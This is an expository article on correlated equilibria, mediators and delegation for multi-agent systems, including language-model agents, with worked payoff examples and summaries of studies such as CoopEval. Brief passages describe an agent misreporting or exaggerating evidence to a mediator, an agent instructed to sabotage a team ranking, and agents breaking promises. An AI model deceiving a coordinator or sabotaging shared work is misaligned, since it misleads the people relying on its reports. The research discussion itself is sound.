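Private recommendations can raise the agents' total payoff above what any public signal achieves. Suppose two agents from different teams use the same web service. Each can hold back its requests or send them fast. If both hold back, each earns 6. If only one goes fast, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both go fast, the service blocks them and both earn 0. This game is called Chicken, and Garrido-Merchán works through it with these payoffs.

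| | Agent B holds back | Agent B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Agent A goes fast | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The total is highest, at 12, when both agents hold back, but this plan isn't stable because either agent would gain 1 by going fast alone. In the two stable plans without randomness, one agent goes fast and the total is 9. In a third equilibrium, each agent independently holds back with probability 2/3, and the total averages 9.33. A public signal can only switch the agents between these equilibria, so it can't raise the average total above 9.33.

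Now let a program draw from three joint plans. Both agents hold back with probability x. The program splits the remaining probability evenly between the two plans in which one agent goes fast. Each agent learns only its own instruction. For an agent to obey "hold back", it must earn at least as much by obeying as by going fast:

6x + 2 × (1 − x)/2 ≥ 7x + 0 × (1 − x)/2.

This simplifies to x ≤ ½. The total payoff is 12x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 3x, which is highest at x = ½, where it equals 10.5. Garrido-Merchán confirmed with a linear program that no correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total.

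The lottery therefore assigns probability ½ to the plan in which both agents hold back and ¼ to each of the other two plans. An agent that receives "go fast" knows that its partner is holding back, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An agent that receives "hold back" knows there is a 2/3 chance that its partner is also holding back. Obeying averages 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67, and going fast averages 7 × 2/3 = 4.67, so the agent has no reason to disobey.

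This works only because the agents can't see each other's recommendations. If an agent knew that both had been told to hold back, it would go fast to get the 7. A shared log that records both recommendations before the agents act would therefore eliminate the gain.

In the obedience check, an agent told to "hold back" earns exactly the same whether it obeys or goes fast, so a small error in the designer's estimate of the payoffs could lead it to go fast. Lowering x to 0.4 reduces the total only to 10.2 and gives that agent about 0.29 more for obeying than for disobeying.

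### Hiding the team's choice from an opponent

Agents with a common payoff can gain from randomness if somebody is working against them. Suppose two agents must each send half of a file over one of two routes, and an attacker can block one route. They succeed only if both use the open route. If both use the same route every time, an attacker who knows this blocks it and they always fail.

If the agents toss separate coins, they choose the same route half the time, and the attacker has left that route open half the time, so they succeed with probability ¼. Biased coins don't help, because if the agents choose route 1 with probabilities p and q, the attacker can limit their probability of success to the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), which is never more than ¼. A shared coin that the attacker can't see raises the probability to ½, because the agents always choose the same route and the attacker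 can only guess which.

The earlier proof doesn't apply here because the attacker wants the opposite outcome. The attacker can respond to a predictable plan, so the agents benefit from randomizing, and they need to share the randomness to stay coordinated. An attacker who can read the coin can hold their payoff to zero, so the team has to protect its source of randomness from leaks and tampering.

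Duffy and Feltovich describe a 1998 experiment by Moreno and Wooders with the same structure. Two players with identical interests won if they both matched a third player, who wanted to avoid that. Before playing, each player could message one or both of the others. The two allies created a secret signal by messaging each other, and their choices were highly correlated, so independent mixing described their behaviour poorly.

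### Problems that recommendations cannot solve

No lottery can make an agent obey a recommendation if the agent does better by disobeying no matter what the others do. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two companies build agents that bargain over a contract. Each chooses a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and company 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The cheap model is always better for company 1, and the cheap model with the tool is always best for company 2. With these choices, each company earns 3.90. If both used strong models without the tool, company 1 would earn 3.91 and company 2 would earn 4.23. But recommending this fails the obedience test, because each company gains by ignoring the recommendation.

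Changing the rules works better here. If the platform bans the tool, both companies still choose the cheap model but earn 4.62 and 3.85, which raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47. A mediator can also change the outcome by promising payments. In the format game, it could promise company 1 a bonus of 6 if company 1 chooses language while company 2 chooses the structured format. That raises company 1's payoff in this case from −2 to 4, more than the 3 it would get from matching, so language becomes its best choice whatever company 2 does. Company 2 can foresee this and also chooses language, so the mediator never has to pay, though the companies must believe that it would.

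A platform that has information the agents lack can also help by choosing what to reveal. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe developers who each choose a setting, such as how varied their agent's answers should be, without knowing what users prefer. The platform has this information, but it also aims to keep the agents different from each other. It can send each developer a recommendation that combines the users' preference with random noise, with the noise chosen to cancel out across the group. The average setting then reflects what users want, while the individual settings stay spread out.

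Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss two objections to this kind of intervention. The first is that markets may correct themselves, and a badly designed intervention could do more harm than the problem it targets. They accept that many interactions need no mediator and call for methods to identify those that do. The second objection is that mediation may help the group but harm one member. They reply that a designer can require that nobody ends up worse off. Their own tool ban would fail that requirement because it lowers company 2's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85, a tiny loss that would still give company 2 a reason to oppose the ban. All these payoffs are invented, so they illustrate how an intervention can work but not how often real agent markets need one.

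### Whether people follow recommendations

In a correlated equilibrium, each agent has a reason to follow its recommendation only if it expects the others to follow theirs. Economists have tested whether people form that expectation.

The easiest case is a game where one equilibrium is better for everyone but people doubt each other, like the storage agents choosing between a plan worth 10 and a safer plan worth 7. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* tested such a game, building on *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992). Most participants failed to reach the better equilibrium without an assignment, but most reached it every time when they were assigned to it. Assignments that were almost common knowledge worked as well as those that were fully common knowledge. This is encouraging for software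 agents, which rarely have full common knowledge of what the others have read.

Obedience is harder to get when following the advice means giving way. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, used a version of Chicken. Two cautious players earned 39 each, a lone aggressive player earned 48 and left the other with 9, and two aggressive players earned 3 each. The experimenters recommended each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability 0.375 and mutual caution with probability 0.25. A player would average 31.125 if everyone obeyed. A public coin that alternated between the one-sided outcomes would give 28.5, and independent mixing 21. (Duffy and Feltovich give 20.4 for independent mixing, but the payoffs they print imply 21.)

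Duffy and Feltovich report that people followed these recommendations about 80% of the time and earned well above the mixing level but less than the lottery's expected payoff. Cason and Sharma took this as a sign that players often reject advice, which Duffy and Feltovich thought too pessimistic. The payoffs may explain some of the resistance. A player told to be cautious would average 21 whether or not they complied, so even a slight suspicion that the partner might be more cautious than advised made aggression look better.

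*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* also had people play against robots that always followed their recommendations. People then did play the recommended equilibrium, even when another person received the robot's earnings. If envy or a sense of fairness had caused the disobedience in games between people, it should have caused disobedience here too. The better explanation is that people doubted whether others would follow their own recommendations. A designer may therefore get more obedience by showing each agent evidence that its partners comply than by explaining the payoffs again.

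Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people would follow just any advice. They had 192 participants play Chicken with changing partners for 40 rounds, 20 of them with recommendations. Two cautious players earned 7 each, a lone aggressive player earned 9 against 3, and two aggressive players earned nothing. Each participant saw one of four lotteries:

- The "good" lottery gave equal probability to mutual caution and to each one-sided outcome.
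- The "Nash" lottery alternated at random between the two one-sided outcomes, as a public coin would.
- The "bad" lottery was also a correlated equilibrium, but it recommended mutual aggression a fifth of the time.
- The "very good" lottery recommended mutual caution 80% of the time. It paid best if everyone obeyed, but it was not an equilibrium, because a player told to be cautious would gain by being aggressive.

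| Lottery | Payoff to each if everyone obeys | Recommendations followed | Both players followed | Payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 6.00 | 67.2% | 45.4% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54.1% | 26.9% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 59.9% | 38.1% | 5.35 |
| No recommendations | – | – | – | 5.39 |

Some of this obedience is coincidence, since a player who ignored the advice and mixed independently would still have matched it between 48% and 58% of the time, depending on the lottery. For the very good lottery, this chance rate was 58%, so the observed 59.9% in the table is hardly evidence of obedience, and the observed rate fell to 50.8% in the last five rounds. For the good lottery, the chance rate was 53%, well below the observed 73.3%, which rose to 76.2% in the last five rounds. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow advice only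 if it comes from a correlated equilibrium that pays more than the available Nash equilibria.

Players given the good lottery's advice earned 5.44 instead of the predicted 6.33, almost the same as players with no advice, and payoffs did not differ significantly across the four conditions. The benefit comes mainly from both players obeying, and when each obeys about three times in four, both obey only about half the time. Players using the simpler Nash lottery earned slightly more than those using the good one, although they should have earned less. With only four groups of 12 people per lottery, that difference could easily be chance. Still, a designer who doubts that agents will obey reliably has little reason to choose private advice over a public coin for a theoretical gain of a third of a point.

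The instructions told participants that the advice was optional and didn't mention that following it might benefit them. A company can order its own agents to comply, so these rates are more relevant to agents with different owners.

### Recommending actions to software agents

A coordinator that serves agents from several companies may not know their payoffs, and without them it can't write down the obedience inequalities. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a coordinator that never sees payoffs and learns from the agents' actions instead. In each round, it announces a lottery, sends private recommendations and observes what the agents do.

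How much the coordinator can learn about the agents' payoffs depends on how they respond to its recommendations. If the agents are perfectly rational and always take their best action, the coordinator can't fully recover the payoffs, however many rounds it observes, because it sees only each agent's favourite action. It can recover them if each agent may take any action at least as good for it as the recommended one, because the agent then eventually reveals every alternative it prefers to the recommendation. The recovered payoffs may have a different scale or starting point from the real ones, but they lead to the same choices.

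The coordinator can give good advice without recovering the payoffs. Alanqary and colleagues measure its mistakes by how much the agents could gain by departing from its recommendations, added up over all rounds. Under either kind of response, this total grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the guaranteed limit only doubles between round 100 and round 10,000. The limit is also proportional to the number of joint plans, which exceeds a million for the ten agents with four actions each. These guarantees assume that agents understand the announced lottery and expect their partners to follow it, which people in the experiments often did not.

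A coordinator with estimates of the payoffs can instead leave a margin for error. *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) requires each obedience inequality to hold with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the errors in the estimates are normally distributed, this only adds a fixed margin to each inequality, so a linear program can still find the best lottery.

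In the web-service example, the margin lowers the agents' total payoff. Suppose the designer's estimate of what an agent loses by disobeying has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Being 90% sure of obedience then requires an estimated loss of at least 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64, so the program has to lower the chance that both agents hold back from 50% to about 29%. This reduces the total from 10.5 to 9.88. At 99%, the required loss is 1.16, and no lottery can meet it, because an agent told to go fast loses only 1 by holding back. If the program never told anyone to go fast, both agents would gain by doing so.

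Im and colleagues simulated three queues of aircraft competing for two landing sites. Each queue decided which sites to occupy, and the coordinator was uncertain about the queues' costs. Adding a margin for this uncertainty lowered the actual cost by 30–35% at intermediate confidence levels, compared with a lottery that ignored it. Very high confidence levels eventually raised the cost again because they ruled out too many useful joint plans. The simulated queues disobeyed only when doing so lowered their own costs, so the results don't cover agents that misread advice or distrust each other.

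Agents that learn by trial may never come to use recommendations. In *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, a student dissertation from the University of Warwick, Sampat (2026) trained pairs of small neural networks on two-action games, giving each network the payoffs and a private recommendation. At first, training minimised personal regret, or how much more a network could have earned by switching to its best single action, and the networks ignored the recommendations. Making the recommendation signal larger, or combining it with the payoffs so that the network had to process both, still gave a success rate of 0%. Starting with games where following the recommendation clearly earned more raised the success rate to 43%, but in most runs the networks' obedience faded when training moved on to ordinary games.

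An example from Garrido-Merchán helps explain the failure. Suppose a signal makes both players of rock-paper-scissors choose the same move every time, each move equally often. They always draw, and a player who switched permanently to rock would also average a draw, so personal regret is zero. But a player told to play rock knows that the other is playing rock too, and could win with paper. Personal regret doesn't capture this possible gain because it compares the player's results only with those of one fixed action. Detecting the gain requires checking each recommendation separately, as the obedience inequality does.

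Sampat then changed the training objective to obedience regret, which measures how much an agent could gain, after each recommendation, by taking a different action. Success on unseen games averaged 79%, ranging from 68% to 90% over 100 tests. The bar for success was low, since a network passed if its choices changed at all with the recommendation and it gave the recommended action the highest probability. In one example game, a network followed one recommendation about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. If two agents independently follow matching instructions 60% of the time, they match only 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins.

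None of these studies tested language-model agents, which can read "use X" as a plain instruction and so may not need to learn what a signal means. The broken promises in *CooperBench* are a reason not to assume that these agents would follow private advice that leaves them worse off. A designer can test this by sending each possible recommendation many times and comparing the agent's choices with those it makes without one. The comparison matters because an agent that already picks plan X 90% of the time will seem to follow "use X" 90% of the time even if it ignores the message.

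## Handing the choice to a mediator

Unlike the programs in the last section, a mediator can ask the agents what information they have before it sends recommendations. If three storage agents have each run a speed test, the mediator can collect the results and recommend the plan that most of the tests favour. Some mediators can also act for any agent that hands over its decision. This helps when an agent would gain by ignoring a recommendation, or expects that its partner might ignore one.

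### Why agents with one payoff can report honestly

In a communication equilibrium, the agents send private messages to a mediator, the mediator replies, and no agent can gain by changing only its own messages or actions. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) takes this definition from Forges. The agents may lie or say nothing, and the mediator may remember what it hears and pass it on.

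The messages could be very complicated, but the revelation principle lets a designer ignore most of the possibilities. Any equilibrium outcome of a complicated exchange can also be reached with a simple one, in which each agent tells the mediator everything it knows and the mediator tells each agent what to do. The designer only has to check that it is in each agent's interest to report honestly and follow the mediator's instructions.

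Suppose the three storage agents each receive 10 if they all build for the faster plan, 8 if they all build for the slower one, and 0 if any two differ. Plans X and Y are equally likely to be faster. Each agent's private test picks the faster plan 70% of the time, independently of the other tests. The majority of the three tests is then right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

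| How the agents choose | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own test | 3.65 |
| All use X, by a rule fixed in advance | 9.00 |
| All follow agent A's test | 9.40 |
| All follow the majority of the three tests | 9.57 |

Most of the gain comes from the agents choosing the same strategy, whichever it is, and a fixed rule already achieves that. The mediator adds a little more because it uses every agent's evidence.

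Agent A has no reason to lie to this mediator. A's report changes the recommendation only when the other two tests disagree, and the plan that A's test favours is then 70% likely to be faster. In that case, A earns 9.4 on average by reporting honestly and 8.6 by lying. A also has no reason to disobey the recommendation, since building for a different plan from the others earns 0.

The same argument works for any common-payoff game. Let t stand for all the agents' private information together, and suppose the mediator picks the joint action a with the highest expected payoff given t. If one agent lies, disobeys or does both, the result is some other rule, a′(t), for turning the same information into actions. For every t, that rule earns at most what the best action earns, so

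Σ P(t) × E[u(a′(t)) | t] ≤ Σ P(t) × maxₐ E[u(a) | t].

The right side is what the team earns when every agent is honest and obedient. The lying agent receives the team's payoff, so it can't gain by lying. As with a common signal, ignoring the mediator is still an equilibrium, but no agent has a reason to deviate from the honest one.

The best equilibrium is also easier to compute when the mediator remembers what it has learned. In games with several moves, finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Zhang and Sandholm show that finding the best communication equilibrium takes only polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the game. They attribute the difference to memory, because the usual correlated equilibria for such games correspond to a mediator that forgets some of what it has learned.

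### An agent that is sure of its plan

The honesty argument assumes that the mediator and the agents share a prior. If they don't, an agent can have a reason to mislead the mediator even though it has exactly the same goal as the other agents.

Suppose the mediator starts at 50% for each plan, but agent A began with 90% confidence that X is faster. A's test then favours X. If both other tests favour Y, the mediator will recommend Y, since two tests outweigh one. A would disagree even if it saw all three results. Its starting odds of 9 to 1 become

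9 × (7/3) × (3/7) × (3/7) = 27/7,

or 79% for X. By A's reckoning the team would earn 9.59 from X and only 8.41 from Y.

Now suppose the mediator lets agents report several test runs and counts each as independent evidence. If A claims three runs in favour of X when it made only one, the mediator will recommend X whatever the other two agents found. A therefore expects to gain by exaggerating, but by the mediator's prior, the team loses 0.8 whenever the lie changes the choice. If another agent is as sure of Y as A is of X, it has the same reason to exaggerate, and the mediator can then learn little from either report.

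A language-model agent wouldn't have to plan any of this. It could do the same damage by describing a weak result in confident prose.

The designer can prevent the exaggeration by having the mediator read the test logs directly. Zhang and Sandholm analyse such an arrangement, in which agents can withhold information but can't falsify it. The designer can then find the best equilibrium by solving a linear program almost as small as the game itself, so this version also takes the least computation. A could still hide a test that favoured Y, but if the mediator knows that every agent ran exactly one test, it can treat a missing log as a bad result.

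Verified logs do not change the difference in priors. A will still think the recommendation is wrong and may be tempted to disobey, although disobeying alone would earn it 0.

### Weighting the reports

A simple majority works well when the agents are equally accurate. Suppose instead that one agent is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. The majority is right with probability

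0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792.

That is better than the earlier team's result but worse than the 90% accuracy the expert would have achieved alone, because the two weaker agents outvote the expert too often.

To see how much each vote should count, start with two plans that are equally likely to be better. A vote for X from an agent with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of X by p/(1 − p), and a vote for Y divides them by the same amount. If the expert votes for X and the others vote for Y, the odds are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so X is 80% likely to be better. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each agent a voting weight of

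w = log[p/(1 − p)].

The expert's weight is 2.20 and each weaker agent's is 0.41. The two weaker agents have a combined weight of 0.81, so the mediator should follow the expert every time. Outweighing the expert would take six agents of 60% accuracy, all voting the other way. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which studies how to combine language models, includes a proof that these weights are optimal when the models' errors are independent.

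With more than two plans, an agent can deserve some weight even if it is usually wrong. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives the weight as log[pm/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the agent is right and m is the number of wrong answers. The formula treats an agent's mistakes as equally likely to fall on each wrong answer. With four plans, an agent that is right 40% of the time has a weight of log 2, or 0.69. One that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing and has a weight of zero.

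If the agents report probabilities instead of votes, a plain average can waste evidence. If two agents start at 50% for X and each reaches 70% after an independent test, their average is 70%. But the two tests together justify 84%, because the combined odds are (7/3)², or 49 to 9. Averaging is safer when both agents ran the same test or read the same log.

Language models often make the same errors. Suppose an expert that is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62, and two agents that are each right 60% of the time vote against it. If the two agents are independent, their combined weight of 0.81 should win. But if they are copies that always give the same answer, they provide only one agent's evidence, with a weight of 0.41, and the expert should win.

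Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, built a test in which several reports repeated the same tempting but wrong clue. Voting, repeated sampling and debate all preserved the error, but a program that checked each report against its source record removed it. With that check, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 68 percentage points higher than one with 70 billion without it. Han designed the tasks so that checking would be possible. The results show that repetition can lead a vote to the wrong answer, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

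A mediator with enough past cases can avoid assuming independence. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* describes a method that records how often each answer was correct after every possible pattern of votes. Thirteen models choosing between two answers can produce 8,192 patterns, so the method needs many past cases unless the team is small. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* estimates reliability without known answers, which is useful for new kinds of work, but such a method could have trouble telling shared errors from shared knowledge.

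The agents' stated confidence is a weaker basis for the weights. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small trial in which GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. Weighting each answer by a confidence score from 0 to 10 beat a simple majority across eight classification tasks. The paper takes this as a sign that the scores rank answers usefully, but does not claim that they are accurate probabilities. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares training methods and finds that two models with nearly the same accuracy can gain very different amounts from confidence weighting.

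Weighting models by their past reliability makes little difference when they are about equally good. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), a simple majority vote scored 94.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a weighted method scored 94.0%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the weighted method scored 88.0% to the majority's 87.0% and cut the rate of confident errors from 3.4% to 2.3%. A designer with several similar models can start with a simple majority vote and add weights if one model has a clearly better record.

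### When the agents also differ in what they value

So far the agents have disagreed only about facts. If they also have different payoffs, a mediator might average their beliefs, average their values and choose the plan that scores best on the two averages. A mediator that does this can reject a plan that every agent prefers.

Suppose plan X gives agent A 10 if the service mostly reads data and 0 if it mostly writes data, and gives agent B the reverse. Plan Y gives both agents 7 in either case. A puts the chance of mostly reading at 90%, and B puts it at 10%, so each expects 9 from X and prefers it to Y. The mediator averages the agents' beliefs to 50% and their payoffs from X to 5 in either case, so it chooses Y.

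Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this is a general problem. No reasonable rule that combines beliefs and values separately can always respect unanimous preferences, unless it gives one member control. Philippe Mongin proved related results in 1995 for groups that must choose like a single rational decision-maker.

The mediator in the example may not be making a mistake. A and B agree on X only because each holds a confident belief that the other rejects, and at least one of them is badly wrong. A designer may reasonably want to settle the facts before giving their agreement much weight.

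This problem does not arise when all the agents have the same payoff. The expected payoff under their average belief is then the average of their individual expected payoffs, so if every agent ranks one plan above another, the mediator does too. This is another reason to remove private costs before asking a mediator to combine forecasts.

### Whether language-model teams follow their best-informed member

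A designer could let the agents talk until they agree instead of using weights. This works if the agents share what they know and defer to whoever knows most, but language models often do neither.

Psychologists study the first difficulty using hidden profiles, which are problems where the facts everyone has point to the wrong option and the facts only individual members have point to the right one. Human groups spend too much of their discussion on what they all know. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups of language models repeat many of these failures on HiddenBench, a set of 65 such problems.

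Han tested a direct remedy on a task with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, where no agent had enough cards to solve it alone. A program checked each agent's copy of its cards, merged the copies into a single table and gave the table to a final model. With three agents, the answers were right 26% of the time when each agent held two cards and 96% when each held four. When four agents covered all 16 cards, accuracy was 100%. This Llama 8B team scored 58 points higher than a Llama 70B model that worked from the same cards without the merged table. The advantage depends on the clues being easy to check, and Han expects it to disappear where a stronger model can combine the clues by itself.

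Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied the second difficulty, deference, in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. In one set of tests, four agents ranked items for survival on the Moon or at sea, or candidates in a student election. One agent had the information needed for a correct ranking. The team discussed the problem for four rounds, and its members' final answers decided the result. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small and now old models.

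Even when the prompt named the expert and urged the others to defer, the teams' errors were 59% to 82% larger than the expert's, depending on the task. Naming the expert made no clear difference on the two survival tasks. Studies have found that human teams usually perform as well as their expert once they know who it is.

The transcripts suggest that the models compromised when they should have deferred to the expert. In one Moon exercise, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side in heated suits. Another agent said both sides had good points and proposed eighth place. Teams did better when their members deferred more and worse when they made more of these compromises. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. But compromising also kept a single agent instructed to sabotage the ranking from doing much harm.

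Pappu and colleagues then gave stronger models 100 questions from each of five standard tests, covering broad knowledge, science, short facts, very hard exam questions and mathematics. The teams mixed strong and weak models. Here the expert was whichever model did best on each question, so the expert could change between questions.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Discussion, expert not named | Best single model | Discussion, expert named | At least one model correct |
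|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five tests. They fell short of the standard in the table's last column, which no single model reaches, by 3.7% to 24.2%. The paper's conclusion puts their shortfall at 6.3% to 41.1%, but in the table those figures are for teams that did not know who the expert was.

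A real mediator might not do as well, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the expert on each question. With only 100 questions per test, differences of a few points could be chance. The first column is more useful to a designer. An unweighted vote did worse than the best single model on every test, as expected from the arithmetic for one expert and two weaker agents. Discussion recovered some of the loss. A mediator that knew from past results which model was strongest on each kind of question might recover more, though the researchers did not test one.

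This is another reason to question the storage agents privately first and then have a program apply the weights. That way, the mediator gets the expert's original view even if the expert would have softened it in conversation.

### A mediator that acts for the agents

As the last section showed, recommendations fail when an agent does better by disobeying them, whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 2. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. An agent therefore earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

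Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator can change this because agents may delegate their move to it. It announces beforehand that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and that if only one delegates, it will defect for that one. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
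| A delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gets A at least as much as defecting whatever B does, and more if B delegates too. B can't exploit A by staying out. A mediator that always cooperated for agents who delegated would allow this, because B could stay out, defect and get 3.

The bad equilibrium remains. If B defects, A earns 1 whether it defects or delegates, so when both agents defect, neither has a reason to change.

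*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) summarises two results of Monderer and Tennenholtz that make the idea practical. The agents need only one message, which they send to delegate. In every symmetric game, where the agents are interchangeable, some mediator makes it an equilibrium for all of them to delegate and gives them the highest total payoff the game allows.

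In the symmetric web-service game from the last section, private recommendations could raise the two agents' total to 10.5 at most, because an agent told to hold back had to be unsure what its partner would do. A mediator can raise the total to 12 by holding back for both agents if both delegate and going fast for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other then earns 6 by delegating too and at most 2 by staying out. This works even if the agents can read the whole plan.

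The same design helps agents that share a payoff but doubt each other. In the storage variant where both agents earn 10 from X, 7 from Y and 0 from a mismatch, suppose the mediator chooses X if both delegate and Y for a lone delegator. An agent that would otherwise play safe with Y loses nothing by delegating. Both agents get 10 if its partner delegates too, and they still get 7 if the partner chooses Y without delegating. If the partner chooses X without delegating, however, both get 0. For a lone delegator, the mediator should therefore choose whatever an independent agent is most likely to choose.

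### Testing delegation with language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language models design and use mediators. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player game about paying into a common fund, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other's price.

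Each player first proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would take for each possible number of players who delegated to it. The players then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most approvals won. Ties were broken at random. Each player then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or act alone. Tewolde and colleagues offered only one mediator because a choice among several similar ones would have created a new coordination problem.

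| Game | Payoff if all defect | Average without a mechanism | Average with a mediator | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Common fund | 1 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 5 |
| Trust game | 4 | 4.56 | 8.83 | 10 |

On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average score rose from 0.072 without a mechanism to 0.695 with a mediator. It reached 0.801 with contracts, which let players agree to pay each other for cooperating, and 0.587 when players faced the same partner repeatedly.

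With a mediator, both Gemini versions and Claude scored between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models gradually replaced weaker ones, the score rose to 1.000 with a mediator and fell to 0.021 without a mechanism.

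In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the mediators the models proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o and one other model often proposed mediators that didn't work.

*CoopEval* also proves that a mediator can help in any game where some equilibrium is worse for everyone than another outcome. If all the agents delegate, the mediator produces the better outcome. Otherwise, it plays the bad equilibrium's strategies for the agents that did delegate, so an agent that stays out gets no more than it would in the bad equilibrium. But the proof shows only that the better outcome is possible. All four games still have an equilibrium in which everybody defects and nobody uses the mediator.

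These results may not apply to agents that share a goal, because the prompts told every player to "maximize your total points". If the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each received the pair's combined payoff, they would get 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating would then be best whatever the other player did, so there would be no dilemma. We therefore can't use the rise from 0.072 to 0.695 to estimate how much a mediator would help a team.

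A fifth game, the stag hunt, is closer to a team's problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can choose a smaller, safer prize. The storage choice between a better plan and a safer one has the same structure. Without a mechanism, the players averaged 3.67, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o often failed to reach the better equilibrium. With a mediator, the average rose to 4.71, close to the 5 that the most successful players earned.

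Other mechanisms worked at least as well in this game. Players averaged 4.79 when they played repeatedly with one partner, and 4.89 or 4.96 when they could see their partners' records, depending on how much of the record they saw. The simulated population reached 5 with no mechanism once the more successful models had taken over. Agents that meet often or run on capable models may not need a mediator for a problem like this.

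Some of the findings should carry over to teams. Current models can write a simple rule for a mediator and judge other models' rules, and they usually delegate when it benefits them. A weak model may fail to delegate even when it has nothing at stake, so a designer who controls the agents should make delegation compulsory. The mediators in *CoopEval* had to take the same action for every delegator, which works for choosing a storage plan but not for the tunnel game, where one player has to go first.

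### Mediators that learn what to do

All the mediators described so far needed someone to write down the game. Ivanov and colleagues had already tried to train one in 2023, alongside agents that were small neural networks learning by trial and error. When they rewarded the mediator only for raising the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate, or stayed out to exploit those that did. Adding constraints that made delegation worthwhile for each agent addressed this. The mediator also gained influence when agents had to delegate for several steps at a time.

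A mediator that doesn't know the agents' payoffs can try to learn them by offering money. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) analyses a mediator that sends recommendations, promises payments and sees only how each game ends. With high probability, the gap between its result and the best one it could steer the agents to shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, and its average payment shrinks roughly as T^(−1/8). Halving the bound on the gap therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds, and halving the bound on payments about 256 times as many. That is slow for a team of coding agents, but could be acceptable for a platform that handles millions of transactions. The mediator in this analysis also pursues its own objective, so the agents benefit only if someone has given it a good one.

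Liu, Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, trained a mediator for language-model agents that often settled on poor equilibria. The mediator learned only from the group's total payoff and had no access to the agents' internals. In classic two-player games, it did better than either never or always intervening. It learned to step in where the agents had trouble coordinating and to leave them alone otherwise. This restraint is valuable because unnecessary advice could disturb a convention that already works.

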